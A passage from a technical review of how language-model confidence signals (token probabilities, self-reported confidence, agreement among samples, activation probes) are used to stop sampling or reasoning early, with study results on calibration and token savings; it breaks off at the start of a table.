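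- 12 scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125.
- 18 scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.0563.
- "Other" scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0031.

The probability of 18 is therefore 78%, although 12 has more votes. If the responses agree, the method can stop quickly. Two matching responses with confidence 0.9 give their answer a probability of 98.8%.

If the confidence values are correct and the other assumptions hold, an answer accepted at a threshold of 95% has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Real scores don't meet those conditions, so Aghazadeh and colleagues also prove a weaker result. Each response adds ln[C(K − 1)/(1 − C)] to the evidence for its answer. With enough samples, the method settles on the right answer if that answer gains more evidence per sample on average than any wrong answer. If a wrong answer gains more on average, the probability of the right answer goes to zero.

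That condition is hard to meet when a model prefers a wrong answer. If the model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%, each right response must add more than 7/3 as much evidence as each wrong one. With three candidate answers and a confidence of 0.9 for the wrong responses, the right ones would need a confidence of about 0.998. Token-probability scores tend to cluster near 0.9, so a gap that large between right and wrong responses will be rare.

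Aghazadeh and colleagues tested several scores with two 7-billion-parameter models and a limit of 16 responses. The table shows the most efficient of the token-probability scores, which averages the least probable tenth of a response's tokens. (They name it after Fu and colleagues' bottom-10% confidence, but it uses individual tokens instead of windows.)

| Test | Fixed 16: accuracy | Adaptive-Consistency: responses | Adaptive-Consistency: accuracy | CGES: responses | CGES: accuracy |
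|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2% | 5.0 | 94.2% | 2.4 | 94.1% |
| MATH-500 | 81.2% | 7.4 | 81.2% | 4.9 | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 9.8 | 77.3% | 5.6 | 77.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.1% | 8.6 | 62.0% | 8.3 | 61.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 12.4 | 48.1% | 12.4 | 47.9% |
| **Average** | **73.0%** | **8.6** | **72.6%** | **6.7** | **72.5%** |

CGES reduced the average from 16.0 responses to 6.7, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Compared with Adaptive-Consistency, it saved two to four responses on each of the maths tests and almost none on the multiple-choice ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold by its accuracy on the same test. They took the lowest threshold with accuracy within 0.2 points of the fixed vote's, or the highest one available if none qualified.

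Early stopping may not explain the whole two-point loss on GPQA. In a separate run with a limit of four responses, Adaptive-Consistency used all four on every GPQA question and still scored 2.4 points below a plain vote among four. Some other difference, such as how the programs break ties, must have contributed to that gap.

The savings depended more on discrimination than on calibration. Aghazadeh and colleagues also tried a separate reward model as the source of confidence. The reward model's calibration error was 0.05 on both GPQA and MATH-500, but its AUROC was 0.69 on GPQA and 0.95 on MATH-500. At the same threshold, CGES saved 13% of responses on GPQA and 71% on MATH-500.

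CGES may not finish sooner than a fixed vote, even when it uses fewer responses. It must request them one at a time because each response affects whether another is needed, while a fixed vote can request all 16 at once.

### Ending weak traces early

The methods so far save whole responses. Fu and colleagues' DeepConf can also stop a trace before it is complete, which matters when one trace runs to tens of thousands of tokens. It works as follows:

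1. Generate 16 complete traces for the question and compute the lowest-group confidence of each.
2. Set a cutoff from those 16 scores. The aggressive version, DeepConf-low, uses a level that only the top 10% reach. The cautious version, DeepConf-high, uses one that the top 90% reach.
3. Generate more traces, and end any trace as soon as the average over its current window falls below the cutoff.
4. Take a vote among the traces that pass, weighted by confidence. Stop when one answer has at least 95% of the weight, or at a limit such as 512 traces.

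The cutoff is relative to other traces for the same question, so the method needs no labelled data. But some traces will always pass, even if every trace is wrong.

The table compares DeepConf with a plain vote among 512 traces on three maths competitions.

| Model | Test | Plain vote: accuracy | DeepConf-high: accuracy | DeepConf-high: tokens saved | DeepConf-low: accuracy | DeepConf-low: tokens saved |
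|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 24% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 34% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 37% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

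These savings come from both cutting weak traces and stopping on agreement. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens across the test. With DeepConf-low, cutting weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and the 95% agreement rule reduced it to 66 million. With DeepConf-high, cutting traces saved only 6 million tokens, and the agreement rule saved another 106 million. A plain vote with an agreement rule might have saved nearly as much as DeepConf-high, but the paper compares both versions of DeepConf only with a fixed vote.

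For DeepSeek-8B on the same test, cutting traces mattered more. It reduced the total from 355 million tokens to 151 million, and the agreement rule then reduced it to 78 million.

Discarding weak traces can also change which answer wins. Fu and colleagues kept the top 10% of complete traces, ranked by lowest-group confidence, and took a weighted vote among them. They compared the best accuracy of this method with the best accuracy of a plain vote, each at any number of traces up to 512. Accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations of model and maths test, by up to 9.4 points, and fell in eight, by up to 4.7 points. The average gain was 1.2 points.

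The largest gain and the largest loss both look smaller when counted in problems. DeepSeek-8B's gain of 9.4 points on HMMT 2025 amounts to about three of the set's 30 problems. Qwen3-8B had the largest loss, on AIME 2025, where the most confident traces tended to agree on wrong answers. Keeping the top 90% of traces was safer but did little to improve accuracy, with changes between −0.2 and +0.7 points.

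### Why weighting votes does so little

Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by confidence improves on a plain vote among eight responses. He used six signals as weights, including log-probability, token entropy and trace length, and added a seventh method that combined all six. Eight models and five tests gave 280 comparisons in all.

None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correcting for their number. Without the correction, five passed the usual 5% significance level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other 43.7%, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall, which would be too small for a test of this size to detect.

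Weighting the votes can break ties but rarely changes the result otherwise, because the weights are usually too similar. To overturn a 5–3 vote, the three minority responses need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the other five. If confidence ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, the largest possible ratio is 1.12. The logarithmic weights in CGES raise it only to 1.5 over that range with three candidates.

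Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with far more traces. Across 23 combinations of model and test, a plain vote among 512 traces averaged 83.0% accuracy, and weighting the votes by average, lowest-group or bottom-10% confidence gave the same figure. Accuracy rose only when they discarded the least confident 90% of traces before the weighted vote, to 83.9% with average confidence and 84.4% with lowest-group confidence.

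Filtering is an extreme form of weighting, because it gives nine out of ten traces a weight of zero. A large minority of wrong traces can't outvote the right ones if the filter removes them. Althoubi says that his result doesn't cover filtering. His experiment could hardly have tested this form of it, since the top 10% of eight responses is less than one response.

His result also doesn't conflict with the savings from ReASC and CGES, which achieve their aim of reaching about the same accuracy with fewer responses. A developer can reasonably use token probabilities to stop sooner on easy questions, but shouldn't expect a weighted vote to correct the model's mistakes.

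### Separating questions and separating answers

A high AUROC across a whole test doesn't mean that a score can improve a vote. Suppose nine of ten responses to an easy question are right and all ten have a score of 0.9, while only one of ten responses to a hard question is right and all ten have a score of 0.6. If we pool the 20 responses, the AUROC is 0.90. Within either question it is 0.5, because every response has the same score. The score would work well to decide which question needs more sampling, but weighting the vote on either question by it would give the same result as a plain vote.

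Bahuguna measured answer-token margins, which come close to this case. Across GPQA Diamond, large margins (above 10) were slightly more common among right responses than among wrong ones (+0.0586), but this did not hold among responses to the same question (−0.0142, 95% interval −0.050 to 0.022).

The margins were very large even for responses that disagreed with the plurality answer. On 69 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for a final test, these responses had a median margin of at least 20.4, which means odds of more than 700 million to one. His explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. The letter's probability then shows how clearly the reasoning led to that option, whether or not it was sound.

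Bahuguna also tested a gate based on the entropy of the model's token predictions, averaged over the whole trace, but this average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The traces averaged 602 tokens, and only one of those was the answer. In a sample of the data, mean entropy was 0.2232 over the whole trace, 0.2237 without the answer token and 0.0536 at the answer token. For Qwen, the gate scored 31.84% on 151 questions, compared with 31.82% for a single response and 31.79% for a vote among 64 responses.

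ReASC's first-response gate mainly has to separate questions that need one response from questions that need more, while weighted voting and DeepConf's filter have to separate responses to the same question. The gains from filtering suggest that lowest-group confidence can sometimes do this, perhaps because it reflects weak stretches of reasoning that can't be detected from the final letter. Bahuguna also notes that Taubenfeld and colleagues had found some separation within questions for every signal they tested. His own result covers one small model without a reasoning mode and one multiple-choice test, and he didn't build a gate that uses the margin.

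Switching reasoning on can also change how a score relates to correctness. Althoubi's combined method gave each of its six signals a weight, which was positive if higher values predicted right answers. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the log-probability of the answer was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer token counted as evidence of an error. For the 32B version, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 and −0.379. The weight was negative in all four of the study's reasoning configurations and in one of the four others.

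These weights come from a model that also includes agreement, trace length and other signals. A negative weight means that a higher log-probability predicts errors among responses that are similar on the other signals. It doesn't prove that a higher log-probability would predict errors if used alone. But a developer can't assume that a combination of signals tuned in one mode will work in another, even when both modes use the same language model.

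Applying the score to a different model is riskier still. When Althoubi fitted the combined score on Gemma-3 and applied it to Olmo-3, its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3. Its ranking of right and wrong answers held up better, so the score may still be useful on a new model if the developer sets a new threshold.

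## Asking the model how confident it is

Many providers don't return token probabilities, but a developer can still ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer. This adds only a few tokens to a response and works with any model that follows the request. But the same model produces both the answer and the rating, so whatever caused a wrong answer can also cause a high rating.

### Forms of self-report

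The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Software then extracts the number from the text. This extraction can fail, as when Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 AIME problems and the parser found a number for only three.

A confidence rating is easier to extract from a structured reply. The developer defines a format with named fields, such as "answer" and "score", and the software blocks any token that would break the format.

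*P(True)* measures confidence with a token probability instead of a number the model writes. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". If "True" has a probability of 72% and "False" 18%, rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives a score of 80%. This requires a second call to the model and access to token probabilities. Huang and colleagues used a version of this method for their stopping rule, asking "Is the answer correct?"

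Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and found that models have useful information about which questions they can answer correctly. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that when models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was systematically too high, especially on hard questions.

### Calibration varies by task

Some newer models are better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 0.169 for version 4 to 0.110 for version 4.5 and 0.096 for version 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but smaller model than GPT-5, had an error of 0.344, compared with GPT-5's 0.067.

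Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at detecting AI-generated portraits, with average confidence 0.1 points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). But when the same model answered questions as an agent in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only 82% were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated on that test.

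The gap was much wider for unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then attempt them. An audit left 87 valid problems. The model's average forecast of success on these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

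These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

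The model made these forecasts before working on the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished answer. The selection also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list limited to forecasts of at least 50% tends to include problems where the model overestimated its chances and leave out those where it underestimated them. Such forecasts could help a developer decide which questions should get more computation, but not estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed.

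The wording of the request also affects calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text was faithful to its source. The paper's own prompts improved calibration on every model, old and new.

### A self-score as a gate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores as gates. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions, of which 98.5% came from SQuAD, a test where the answer appears in a given passage. About 81% of its answers were right. The table compares five of the scores:

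- The *self-score* is a structured rating that the model gives along with its answer.
- The *judge* is the same model in a separate call, which gives a short reason and then a probability that the answer is correct.
- The *typed-decision model* is a separate model, called Laya, built to output probabilities for such questions instead of text.
- The *token probability* is the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer.
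- The *trained classifier* reads Gemma's internal state after the answer. Alves and Vermeersch trained it on about 75,000 graded answers.

| Score | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 | Right answers accepted at 0.5 | AUROC | ECE | Share of answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 91.0% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Typed-decision model | 69.9% | 97% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
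| Judge | 59.7% | 94% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 44.4% | 87% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Trained classifier | 17.9% | 76% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |

Out of 1,000 answers, about 200 would be wrong, and 182 of those would pass the self-score threshold. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because no threshold reached even 90% accuracy. The self-score still had one of the lowest calibration errors, because most of its ratings were close to the model's overall accuracy.

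The classifier's scores, by contrast, were too low, which gave it the highest calibration error, but it ranked answers best. Rescaling the scores against graded answers cut this error to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

The judge did better than the self-score, which suggests a separate call is worth trying. Asking for a self-score in the same reply can also affect the answer. On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 60.4% when the reply included a self-score and 65.4% when it didn't.

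The comparison with the classifier is less fair, because the classifier was trained on graded answers to similar questions and the self-score was not. On the six other sets, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.82, still well above the self-score's 0.60. But even with a threshold chosen on those same answers, the classifier could accept only 20.7% of them if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct.

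All these results come from one small model that is far behind current ones, and the study didn't test agreement among samples. They are good evidence that a self-score can fail completely as a gate, but they don't show how often that happens with a frontier model. (Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consultancy that funded the study.)

### Too few values for a threshold

Self-reports also tend to repeat the same few numbers. Gemma's self-score took only eight distinct values across the 10,705 answers.

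In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) measured how much this limits a gate. They tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and question set. Within each combination, stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of six. In the median combination, 58% of answers shared the most common level.

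A gate has to accept or reject all answers with the same confidence level. If 58% of answers have a confidence of 95% and another 20% are higher, the gate can accept 20% of answers or 78%, but nothing in between. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on one of the tests, so the only real choice was whether to accept answers at the lower one.

When Sun and colleagues asked the model for confidence scores to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. Adding random noise to the scores also creates more levels, but in 17 of 18 combinations it did not change the share of answers a gate could accept.

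Combining ten sub-questions about each case raised the median number of levels to 228 but took ten times as many calls, and it improved the ranking in only four of the 25 combinations. For the two models that returned token probabilities, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave 46 to 91 levels after rescaling, with only one call.

Sun and colleagues also defend stated confidence, arguing that its bad reputation comes partly from how researchers measure it. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence is giving "yes" a probability of 5%. Researchers who rank cases by the probability of "yes" therefore have to use 5% for that answer, and using 95% would make a good score look bad. After this conversion, stated confidence averaged 0.80 on a scale where random ranking should score 0 and perfect ranking 1.

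The correction is right, but it helps a stopping rule less than it seems to. The measure tests whether "yes" cases rank above "no" cases, and a model can do well on that just by answering correctly. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, its converted scores separate the two kinds of case well. But a stopping rule can't use those scores to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model states the same confidence for both.

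Scores on this scale are also generous. GPT-5 nano gave every case the same confidence and was about as accurate as always choosing the more common answer, yet its published results work out to about 0.5.

### Confidence and commitment

A model's reported confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first-stage prompts didn't mention the second stage.

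Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model went on to give it. Across eight models and four tests, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the model's choice than for correctness. For correctness it ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, so the ratings contained some information about which answers were right. For confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options, the two AUROCs did not differ reliably.

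That difference alone doesn't prove that the rating measures something besides correctness. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is low, the rating will predict that choice very well even if the rating is purely an estimate of correctness. It will predict correctness less well, because some answers given 80% confidence will be wrong.

Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without extended reasoning and removed the part of their ratings that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). This suggests that part of the rating reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, whether or not it is right. This interpretation depends on the option probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is less likely to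 hold for reasoning models, where the self-report predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also examined the internal state of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered, before it was asked to choose. From this state, a simple classifier predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the state in a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

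A gate based on the model's self-reported confidence tends to accept the answers the model would give anyway. If the prompt already allows the model to reply "I don't know", the gate may add less protection than you would expect from its threshold.

### Does longer reasoning raise false confidence?

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that longer reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. They propose that the first few steps commit the model to a hypothesis and later steps mostly support it. This makes the text more consistent, which raises the stated confidence even though the answer is still wrong.

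The experiment used 47 trick questions and four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The average confidence values were calculated from the published accuracy and gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
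| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

These figures mostly contradict the paper's title. Confidence rose by three points between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, but accuracy rose by 28, so overconfidence fell by half. Ten of the paper's 11 examples of confident errors come from the condition without reasoning.

The paper bases its case for drift on calibration error, which peaked at light reasoning, but those values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the confidence and accuracy figures. Calibration error is an average of absolute gaps, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With heavy reasoning, that gap is 0.245, but the published error is 0.015. Only 574 of the study's 1,368 responses were usable, and a model may be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure.

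*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) has better evidence for the effect. On questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, calibration error rose with more reasoning. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the calibration error is the average confidence in wrong answers. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Both results can be true, because longer reasoning can correct many errors, which reduces overconfidence overall, while making the model more confident in the errors that remain. A developer who changes the reasoning effort should therefore recheck the threshold.

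### Training better self-reports

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this work to 2022, when Mielke and colleagues trained dialogue systems to hedge about as often as they were wrong. That year, Lin and colleagues also trained a model to add a probability to each answer, using what amounts to a proper scoring rule.

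A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 95% has one of 0.27. Training that minimises this penalty therefore discourages exaggeration.

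The penalty works as intended only if the training labels record whether answers were right. Huang and colleagues instead used targets based largely on agreement among sampled answers. A self-report trained on these targets is partly an estimate of that agreement, obtained with less compute, so combining the two may add little information.

The experiments don't identify the cause, but Kumaran suggests that current training may reward confidence signals that control a model's caution and style without tying them closely to correctness. If so, training may need to change both the model's stated confidence and the internal state behind it.

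### Combining self-reports with agreement

In a small test, Ding found that neither the model's self-reported confidence nor the agreement among its sampled answers was clearly better at predicting correctness. GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 GPQA questions, and Ding measured the rank correlation between each signal and whether the most common answer was right.

| Signal | Questions with a score | Correlation with correctness | 95% interval |
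|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Stated confidence, average of ten ratings | 39 | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 |
| Average of the signals' ranks | 50 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.55 |

The intervals overlap so much that a different set of questions could easily change the order of the signals. Only 39 of the questions had a stated confidence score, so that result isn't directly comparable with the others. Combining the signals didn't improve on agreement alone.

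Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found a much clearer benefit. They tested three mid-sized open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. To get their combined score, they averaged agreement with the mean stated confidence of the responses that gave the plurality answer. The table shows the average AUROC in each subject area.

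| Signal | Responses | Maths | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

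On average, combining both signals from two responses ranked answers better than using either signal alone from eight. The exceptions were law, AIME and GPQA Diamond, where one of the eight-response signals was slightly better. In law, a single stated confidence was barely informative, with an AUROC of 0.574.

Agreement and stated confidence work well together partly because each can distinguish answers that the other can't. With two responses, agreement is 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't. A matching pair with 90% confidence gets a combined score of 0.95, while a mismatched pair can't score above 0.75, however high its confidence. Any matching pair with more than 50% confidence therefore ranks above every mismatched pair, and stated confidence orders the answers within each group.

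Stated confidence can also help when every response agrees, but only if it tends to be lower for shared wrong answers than for shared right ones. If the model is equally confident in both, a score that combines confidence with agreement will rate them equally. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this problem in CABStop, a stopping rule they propose but didn't test. It ends the reasoning when stated confidence exceeds an estimate of accuracy, such as agreement among samples, by a set margin. If every sample gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, the gap between confidence and agreement is small and the rule doesn't trigger.

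A developer can check for this with questions whose answers are known. Among the answers on which all the samples agreed, they can compare the model's stated confidence when it was right and when it was wrong. If the average is 95% for both groups, the self-report can't help the gate catch those errors, even if its AUROC over the whole test is high.

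## Stopping partway through one chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a single response can use more tokens than a vote among several short ones. DeepConf stops low-confidence traces early and discards them. Early-exit methods also cut the reasoning short, but they return the answer the model has reached so far.

Stopping early could save many tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It located the first point in each chain of reasoning where the model, if interrupted, would already give its eventual answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. No stopping rule can save all of them, because the point can be identified only after the chain has ended. The first match may also be luck, since a model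 guessing among four options has a one in four chance of matching its eventual answer.

### Drawing and scoring trial answers

A *trial answer* is an answer drawn from the model before its reasoning has finished. Most early-exit methods use trial answers in the following way:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, a set number of tokens or a word like "Wait".
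2. The software adds a phrase that forces an answer. For maths problems, Min and colleagues add "The final answer is" and an opening \boxed{, and the model fills in the rest.
3. The software scores the trial answer.
4. If the score passes a test, the software ends the reasoning and returns an answer. Otherwise it removes the trial answer and the model continues from the checkpoint.

A method called DEER measures the model's confidence in a trial answer by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It stops the reasoning if this mean is above 0.95. For example, if the trial answer is "42" and its two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, the mean is 0.96 and the reasoning ends. If the second probability is 0.90, the mean is 0.94 and the reasoning continues.

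Dynasor instead checks for consistency and stops when several trial answers in a row are identical. Min and colleagues studied this signal with three identical answers. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) required eight when they ran Dynasor in *TERMINATOR*, with the trial answers drawn 64 tokens apart.

Trial answers also use tokens, so a model that keeps failing the test can use more than it would have without interruptions. With an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GPQA Diamond, DEER used an average of 28,931 tokens per question, compared with 7,001 for uninterrupted reasoning.

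### Why trial answers are not separate votes

Three identical trial answers from one chain of reasoning are much weaker evidence than a 3–0 vote among independently sampled answers. Each trial answer depends on all the text before it, so successive ones share nearly all of their reasoning.

Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a problem contain the same sign error near the start, which leads to the answer 12. Three separate responses will all contain the error only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But within one response that contains it, trial answers will tend to be 12 until the model corrects the error, so three in a row can agree on 12 in up to 30% of responses.

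Placing the checkpoints closer together makes this worse, because the model has less time to find a mistake between trial answers. If a paragraph only restates the one before it, the trial answer is unlikely to change. Identical trial answers show only that the latest stretch of reasoning hasn't changed the answer. The vote-counting rules for separate responses, including the anytime-valid tests, therefore don't keep their error rates when applied to trial answers.

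### How often the first exit is wrong

Min and colleagues tested each of the two signals on its own. They took completed chains from their five models on five tests, drew a trial answer after every reasoning step, and found where each signal would first have stopped the model. The table shows how often the trial answer at that point was wrong, averaged over the five models. The last column, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, shows how often the full chain ended in a wrong answer.

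| Test | Confidence above 0.95: wrong | Three identical answers: wrong | Full chain: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.9% | 37.0% | 8.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.2% | 64.2% | 43.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4% | 76.5% | 32.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 68.1% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6% | 74.6% | 42.0% |
| **Average** | **44.4%** | **64.1%** | **32.4%** |

The worst results were on AIME with the Nemotron model. Its answer at the first exit was wrong 83% of the time on both years' exams when the exit was based on consistency, and 69% of the time on the 2025 exam when it was based on confidence. On GPQA Diamond, exits based on confidence were wrong slightly less often than full chains. That comparison may make the confidence signal look better than it is, because the exit figures leave out questions where the signal never triggered, and those are probably harder than average.

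A wrong exit lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected the answer later. If the full chain also ends in a wrong answer, stopping early just saves tokens. Min and colleagues found that the full chain reached the right answer after 42% of the wrong exits based on confidence and 55% of those based on consistency. Multiplying these shares by the average failure rates suggests that about 19% of first exits based on confidence, and 35% of those based on consistency, gave a wrong answer where the full chain would have given the right one.

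Some early exits prevent errors instead, because a model can reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. The analysis doesn't count these cases, so the net loss is smaller than 19% and 35%.

Qwen3-30B, the most accurate of the five models, had the highest share of wrong exits that more reasoning would have corrected, at 57% for confidence and 66% for consistency. Stopping early loses more correct answers when a model is better at correcting itself.

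Min and colleagues also tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight identical answers, using one model on OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond. No setting both avoided most wrong exits and saved many tokens.

These failure rates are not for the complete versions of DEER and Dynasor that developers would run. Min and colleagues also tested those versions, along with Answer Convergence, which stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and their own method, PUMA. The table averages the results over the five models.

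| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 67.6% | – |
| Answer Convergence | 29.1% | 85% |
| Dynasor | 62.2% | 8% |
| DEER | 67.0% | 7% |
| PUMA | 68.3% | 26% |

DEER lost less than a point of accuracy, far less than one would expect from the 44% failure rate. This is probably partly because it draws trial answers only where the model changes direction, so there are fewer points at which a temporary guess could end the reasoning. Its average token saving is low partly because it used 31% more tokens than the full chain with Nemotron. It saved 9–22% with the other four models.

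### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

PUMA draws a trial answer only after the reasoning starts to repeat itself. A small model converts each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its content. PUMA compares this list with the one for the previous step and marks the step as redundant if their similarity is above 0.35.

The software then draws a trial answer, and another at the next redundant step. It ends the reasoning if the first answer has a confidence above 0.98 and the second matches it with a confidence at most 0.03 lower. If a chain keeps repeating itself without passing this test, a fallback rule can end it after 50 steps, provided the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

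Each part of the method helped preserve accuracy. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, PUMA saved 35.6% of tokens at 60.2% accuracy. Testing trial answers at every step, instead of only at redundant ones, raised the savings to 46.0% but lowered accuracy to 56.1%. Removing the confidence requirement lowered accuracy further, to 53.7%.

PUMA's average accuracy is slightly higher than the full chain's, but that depends on how the tests are weighted. The average counts AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, as much as OlympiadBench, which has 675. PUMA gained 4 points on AIME 2024, or about one problem per model, and lost 1.4 points on OlympiadBench. If every question counts equally, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points, which is still a small loss for saving a quarter of the tokens.

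The savings also made responses faster, by a factor of 1.40 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.28 with the 14-billion-parameter one. DEER was slower than the full chain with both models because generating trial answers took time.

Training PUMA's redundancy detector requires examples of redundant steps but no answer key. Min and colleagues paid about $2,000 for language models to label and write these examples, and got about 700,000 training examples. They also tuned the fallback rule separately for each model on a set of competition problems.

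### Reading the model's internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. It can replace trial answers as the stopping signal and adds little computation, but the developer must have access to the model's internals. Three recent probes predict different things:

- Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predict which option the model will finally choose on a multiple-choice question.
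- Nagle and colleagues predict whether the model's final answer has already appeared in its reasoning.
- Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, predict whether an answer forced at this point would be right.

Only LYNX is trained on correctness. The other two probes are designed to make the model give its eventual answer sooner, even if that answer is wrong. This can save tokens without changing the result, but their confidence isn't evidence that the answer is right.

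| Probe | Training data | Needs an answer key? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
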